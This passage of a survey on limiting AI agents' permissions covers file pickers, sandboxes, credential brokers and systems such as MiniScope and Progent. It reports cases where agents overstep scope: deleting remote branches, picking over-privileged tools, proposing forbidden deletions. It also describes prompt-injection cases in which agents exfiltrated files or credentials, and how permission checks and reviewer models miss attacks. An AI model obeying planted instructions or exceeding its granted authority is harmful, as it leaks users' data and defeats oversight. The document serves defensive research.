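Researchers at Hewlett-Packard showed in the mid-2000s that permission by selection could work for existing Windows programs. Their system, Polaris, ran each protected program under its own restricted account. When a user double-clicked a spreadsheet, Polaris copied the file into a folder the account could reach, started Excel under that account, and kept the copy and the original identical. If the user later chose Open in Excel, Polaris substituted its own dialog, which could show all the user's files, and gave Excel access only to the one the user picked. Excel also had permanent access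 to files it always needed, such as its libraries. A virus in the spreadsheet could damage that spreadsheet but not the user's other documents.

Polaris used copies because programs such as Word save temporary files next to the document. To edit the original, Word would have needed permission to write to the whole folder. Copying also meant that access ended when the synchronization stopped, so no forgotten permissions remained.

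About 25 Hewlett-Packard employees and some outsiders tried the early version of Polaris. Several of them accidentally ran viruses, and the damage stayed within the restricted account. The pilot was not a controlled test. Many games didn't work in Polaris, and because it did not limit network access, a virus could still send the open document to somebody else.

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended the idea from files to cameras, location, the clipboard and other resources. The operating system supplies buttons, called access control gadgets, that developers place in their apps. When Alice presses the camera button in a chat app, the system takes one picture and gives it to the app. The app can't use the camera at any other time.

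The design works only if the user presses the gadget herself and means to. An app therefore can't draw over a gadget or send it artificial clicks. A gadget also becomes active only after it has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an app can't put it under her finger just before she presses.

The right should also last only as long as the task. The design distinguishes single-use, session, scheduled, and permanent access, where a session might be a video recording. Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android apps and found that 62 percent of their uses of protected resources directly followed a user action. Only five apps needed permanent access, for instance to react to incoming text messages. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, a later study, suggests that separate prompts may be unnecessary for resources that apps use mostly in response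 to the user, but that background use needs its own authorization.

A malicious developer can still trick people into granting a permission by selection. Roesner and colleagues describe a game of noughts and crosses in which the noughts are really buttons that share the player's location. They argue that people can be tricked into accepting prompts too, and that a developer who builds such a game clearly intends to deceive.

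An agent that clicks and types may also be able to operate the file picker, and the system would then treat the agent's choice as Alice's. Selection protects her from such an agent only if the system can distinguish physical from artificial input, as the gadgets require, or if the agent works in a separate session.

### Tidying a folder

Suppose Alice tells an agent to tidy her Documents folder, which holds 2,000 files. She wants it to sort them by year, give them sensible names and remove the duplicates.

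If a user wants an agent to delete the duplicate files in a folder, selecting them one at a time would mean doing most of the work herself, because somebody has to decide which files are duplicates before anyone can select them. She can instead select the whole folder, as users of Claude Cowork do, and the agent then can't touch anything outside it. But this also gives the agent access to her tax return and everything else in the folder, and it doesn't specify what the agent may do with each file. Cowork's mode without deletion would prevent the agent from removing the duplicates.

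Permission prompts are no better. Asking her about each file could take up to 2,000 prompts, and Anthropic's testers were catching about one dangerous command in twenty after the first fifty prompts. A single prompt for the whole task would give her no information beyond what was already in her instruction.

Auto mode's classifier would have to determine how much her instruction covers. In a similar example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tried to delete branches on the server. Auto mode should block this, because the request was vague, the deletion was permanent, and the user may have meant only the local copies. Auto mode lets Claude's own editing tools change files inside a project without review, on the grounds that programmers can inspect such changes with version control, but few people use version control for their letters and tax returns.

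Combining folder selection with a single approval prompt would suit this task better. Alice selects the folder, which sets the outer limit. The agent then lists the moves, new names and deletions it proposes, grouped so that she can read them, and she approves or corrects the list once. The harness carries out only the approved changes and moves the duplicates to a holding folder instead of deleting them. This is close to what developers wanted in Wu and colleagues' survey. More than half of the answers about what would make them give agents more autonomy called for agents whose work is bounded, observable or reversible. Alice may still overlook a line in a long list, but if the agent has mistaken the signed copy of a contract for a duplicate, she can get it back from the holding folder.

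## The authority an agent keeps inside a sandbox

Alice's agent can misuse any access she grants it, whether she does so by answering a prompt or by selecting a folder. The most serious objection to sandboxing is based on this. A useful agent needs her files, accounts and network connection, and with those it can delete her work, leak her secrets and spend her money. A sandbox that allows useful work therefore seems to allow the harm she cares about most.

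The objection is partly right, but an agent's access to files, accounts and the network doesn't have to be all or nothing. Most tasks need only a small part of each.

### How much access useful work needs

Coding agents can do most of their work under strict limits. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 89 command-line tasks, first with root privileges and an open network, then under rules based on common company policies. Under the strictest rules, the agent ran as an ordinary user, could write to only a few folders and could reach only a fixed list of sites. The researchers found a permitted solution for 82 of the tasks, while the other seven required something the rules forbade.

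The limits lowered success rates by 7 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model, and raised the average cost per task by 16 to 167 percent. Nobody had told the agents about the rules, so they discovered them only when commands failed. Some of the loss might disappear if the harness explained each refusal, as Cursor's does. The tasks also ran in disposable containers and didn't involve anyone's mailbox or bank account, so the results provide little evidence about personal errands.

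There is evidence that agents hold more rights to online accounts than they need. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for services such as Gmail with the actions they offered. Six of the connections had excess rights. ChatGPT's Gmail connection allowed 50 operations, including changing and deleting emails, although 32 would have covered the read-only features it advertised.

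Agents tend to use more authority than they need when they have the choice. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), 6 of 11 agents tested across 544 scenarios chose a tool with unnecessary rights more than 30 percent of the time.

### Two leaks at Anthropic

In a phishing exercise that Anthropic published, Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Nothing stopped the agent from reading the credentials file or contacting an unknown server. Ordinary setup work rarely needs both, so a tighter sandbox would have made the agent only slightly less useful.

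Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. After the exercise, staff shared the prompt on the company's internal Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's own agents read Slack. The company added a marker to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the text.

The other case, which an outside party reported to Anthropic, supports the objection better. A file in a Claude Cowork user's shared folder contained hidden instructions. Claude followed them and uploaded other files from the folder to an attacker's account at Anthropic. Claude had permission to read the folder and to contact Anthropic's service, which Cowork needs to work. The attack didn't break out of the virtual machine, and the network proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination.

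Anthropic now suggests treating each entry in a list of permitted sites as a grant of every function a program can reach through that site. It had previously thought of its own list as a filter on destinations. If Alice permits GitHub so her agent can download a library, an agent with a GitHub login can also publish her files there. If she permits a shop's site so the agent can compare prices, it may also be able to place orders.

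Anthropic fixed this by having a proxy inside the virtual machine pass requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the token that Cowork issued to that machine, so the files can no longer go to a stranger's account. The check has to happen there because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other programs. Most sites are harder to restrict this way because the sandbox's developer neither runs them nor issues their logins.

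### Lending rights instead of handing them over

Developers can often reduce an agent's rights and still let it do its task. They can keep credentials outside the sandbox and have a broker add them to approved requests, as Claude Code does with its experimental placeholders. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) found that NemoClaw, Nvidia's sandboxed setup for general-purpose agents, also stores credentials where the agent can't read them directly.

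A credential broker stops an attacker from copying Alice's mail password and using it next week, but it doesn't stop misuse during the task. If the broker adds her login to any request the agent makes, it becomes a confused deputy, and a hijacked agent can send mail through it. The broker also needs rules about which requests to carry out.

Session tokens limit how long a stolen right can be used. Revoking Cowork's token, for example, leaves the user's own login intact. But copying a folder may take only seconds, so a short-lived token helps mainly against later misuse.

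An agent with read-only access cannot delete data or add false entries. Anthropic points out that a company can use an agent far more widely if the agent can read a production database but not change it. The agent can still leak what it reads, so keeping the data secret also requires limiting what the agent can send.

An agent can leak private data only if it can both read the data and send something out. A developer can give these rights to different agents, much as Sandlock can give them to different stages of a task. Pirch and colleagues stress that limits on sending must cover every channel, including email, chat accounts and shell commands, because an attacker will use whichever one is open.

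Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) apply a similar division to coding agents in *Authority Is Not a String*. Their system, CapScope, gives each helper agent its own rights. One helper may run a project's tests while another edits the code. If the test output contains a planted instruction to change the code, the helper that reads it lacks the right to make the change. They warn that data can still move through a permitted read followed by a permitted write.

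### Summarising invoices and drafting an email

Suppose Alice runs a small business and asks an agent to summarise this month's supplier invoices and draft one email about them to her accountant. Without a sandbox, the agent has all the rights of her account, plus the mail login she gave it. The table shows how far a developer could reduce these rights.

| | Before | After | Harm still possible |
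|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Read and change everything Alice can | Read this month's invoices | The agent omits an invoice or misreads an amount |
| Email | Read, send and delete any message | Save one draft addressed to the accountant | The draft contains false information, and Alice sends it |
| Credentials | Mail login, private keys and cloud credentials | None; a broker holds a mail token for the session | The agent gives the broker a bad draft to save |
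| Network | Any site | Only the service that runs the model | The company behind the model receives the invoices |

The broker is necessary because mail services offer broad permissions. Gmail's permission to create drafts, for instance, also allows sending them. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program access to an online account without revealing their password. OAuth grants permission for a type of operation, such as making transfers, even if the task requires only a transfer of $100 to Bob. In Alice's case, the broker holds the broad permission and offers the agent a single function that saves the draft.

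Suppose one of the invoices contains a prompt injection. Before the reduction, it could have made the agent email Alice's tax return to a stranger. Afterwards, the agent can neither open the tax return nor send anything. But the injection could still make the agent write in the draft that a supplier has a new bank account, and the accountant might then pay a criminal. Writing the draft is part of the task, so a rule about files, sites or tools would not stop this.

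The developer can reduce even this risk by having a separate model call read each invoice and return only the supplier, date and amount. A malicious invoice could then falsify only its own line. Pirch and colleagues propose this kind of separation and found it in none of the four agents they examined. Anthropic adds that an attacker may have influenced the extracted results, so the main agent shouldn't trust them more than the original documents. The developer could also take bank details from Alice's own records, without passing them through the agent.

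### Why the least set of rights is hard to find

The reduced rights suit Alice's task because somebody considered it in advance. A phone app's developer can do this once, but a user gives an agent its task in words at run time. Christodorescu and colleagues add that other people can analyse an app's code to check whether the app needs its permissions. An agent has no fixed program to analyse, because it in effect writes a new one for each request.

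When a user adds a second task, the safest course is to erase everything the agent has read and work out new rights from the new request, but the agent then loses information it may need. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an agent keeps a right after finishing the step that justified it. The paper proposes withdrawing each temporary right when its step ends.

Developers also have to decide how precise the rules should be. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs a tool, which file or recipient the agent may name, how much data the tool returns, and which rights a helper agent receives. A strict rule at one level can leave the agent unrestricted at another. For example, if Alice's agent may use only the email tool but can choose any recipient, it can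 still send her invoices to a stranger.

Sometimes even a known task has no single least-privileged permission. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. A program can use either of two permissions to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's database service. One allows 286 operations across 10 services, including changes to BigQuery data. The other is read-only but allows 565 operations across 27 services. Someone worried about damage would choose the read-only permission, but someone worried about leaks might choose the first.

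Xu found no unique smallest choice of permissions for 30 to 33 percent of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's online services, and for about 3 percent of Google's. Xu generated these tasks from the companies' own tables, so actual agents may encounter the problem at different rates.

A more common problem may be that users don't state important limits. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as restarting services and deleting old files. The agents proposed 143 actions that the benchmark's answer key forbade, and 132 of them broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say that other people's files were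 off limits.

The AI reviewers built into these products approved most of the forbidden actions, and using a stronger model as the reviewer did not reliably help. When the researchers added a statement of the permitted scope to each request, the share of the same recorded actions that the reviewers wrongly approved fell from 67–92 percent to 8–26 percent. When the agents repeated the tasks with the statement, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. These results are close to a best case, because the researchers took the statements from the answer key, while Alice would have to think of the rule herself.

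### Rights derived from the task

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies assign rights by job role only because nobody could adjust an employee's rights for every task. An agent's task is already text, so according to the paper, software can calculate the rights when the work begins.

Language models are unreliable on their own at deciding which permissions an agent needs. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify the files an agent would need to read, write or run for each of 120 tasks. The models often left out necessary permissions and granted unnecessary ones. More reasoning only made each model more consistent in its own kind of error. Because of this unreliability, MiniScope and Progent, two systems from 2025, combine a model's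 output with fixed procedures.

MiniScope, a system by Zhu and colleagues, is a broker between an agent and online services. The agent submits a plan of the operations it intends to perform. MiniScope calculates the smallest set of OAuth permissions that covers the plan, asks the user to approve any new ones, and refuses everything else. It counts a permission as broader if it allows more operations. This fixed rule settles cases like BigQuery's, but it may not match the user's concerns.

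Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with artificial requests for ten real services, including Gmail and Slack. MiniScope added 1 to 6 percent to the running time. Commercial models that chose the permissions themselves found the smallest set only 70 to 83 percent of the time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18 to 60 percent of requests, depending on how cautious they were. At the upper end, users would probably tire of MiniScope's prompts as they do of others.

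*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) sets rules for both tools and their inputs. A model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else. Suppose Alice tells the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Ben. At first, the agent may only search for that email. In it, Ben asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes rules that allow reading mail and posting to Slack.

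An ordinary program, not a model, then compares the old rules P with the proposed rules P′. Progent applies the new rules automatically only if they allow nothing new, that is, if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows. Alice has to approve any other change, such as the new access to Slack. A later rule that limits the posts to her own Slack account takes effect without her approval. If an injected message contains instructions to forward her inbox to a stranger, the agent would need permission to send email, which Alice can refuse.

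Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted prompt injections, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on another benchmark, ASB. The agents still completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without it. These tests assumed a careless user who approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Users had to approve 6 percent of rule changes, so Progent may tire them less than a prompt for every action would.

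CapScope uses the request and the names of the project's files to set a coding agent's maximum rights before the agent reads the files' contents. In tests on five Python repair tasks, injected actions ran in 3 of 75 attempts with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under the alternatives. The agents completed 68 repairs with CapScope and 68 to 72 without it. An approved test command can still run malicious code from the project, so CapScope also needs an ordinary process sandbox.

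Attack benchmarks can make a defence look better than it is, because an attack also fails when the agent ignores the injection. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead tested five defences by giving them forbidden tool calls directly, including calls that no agent had proposed. It based the calls on AgentDojo's tasks and attacks. The table gives the results when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the rules or judged the calls.

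| Defence | Basis for its decisions | Attacks it would allow | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of tool names, for comparison | The tools that the task needs | 99 of 609 | Not measured |
| Claude Code's auto mode | A model's judgment of each call | 74 of 581 | −3.4 points |
| AC4A | Rules that a model writes once per task | 46 of 609 | −35.1 points |
| Progent | Rules that change during the task | 34 of 609 | None |
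| Permission Assistant | A model's judgment of each call | 25 of 609 | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | A planned program and the origin of its data | 16 of 609 | −21.6 points |

Repeated runs of the same defence gave somewhat different results, so small differences in the table mean little. Progent's result is still encouraging, because Progent would have blocked about 94 percent of the attacks with no measured loss in performance on ordinary tasks. CaMeL was stricter but prevented many tasks from finishing.

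In one task, the user asks an agent to read the landlord's notice and adjust a standing rent payment. A list of tool names can't protect the user here, because the correct change and an attacker's change to another payment use the same tool. Progent allowed the correct new rent of 1,200 but would also have allowed a rent of 0.01. CaMeL refused even the correct change.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that needs only the rights the task requires. Progent would let Alice's agent save a draft with the criminal's bank account number in it, because she asked the agent to save one.
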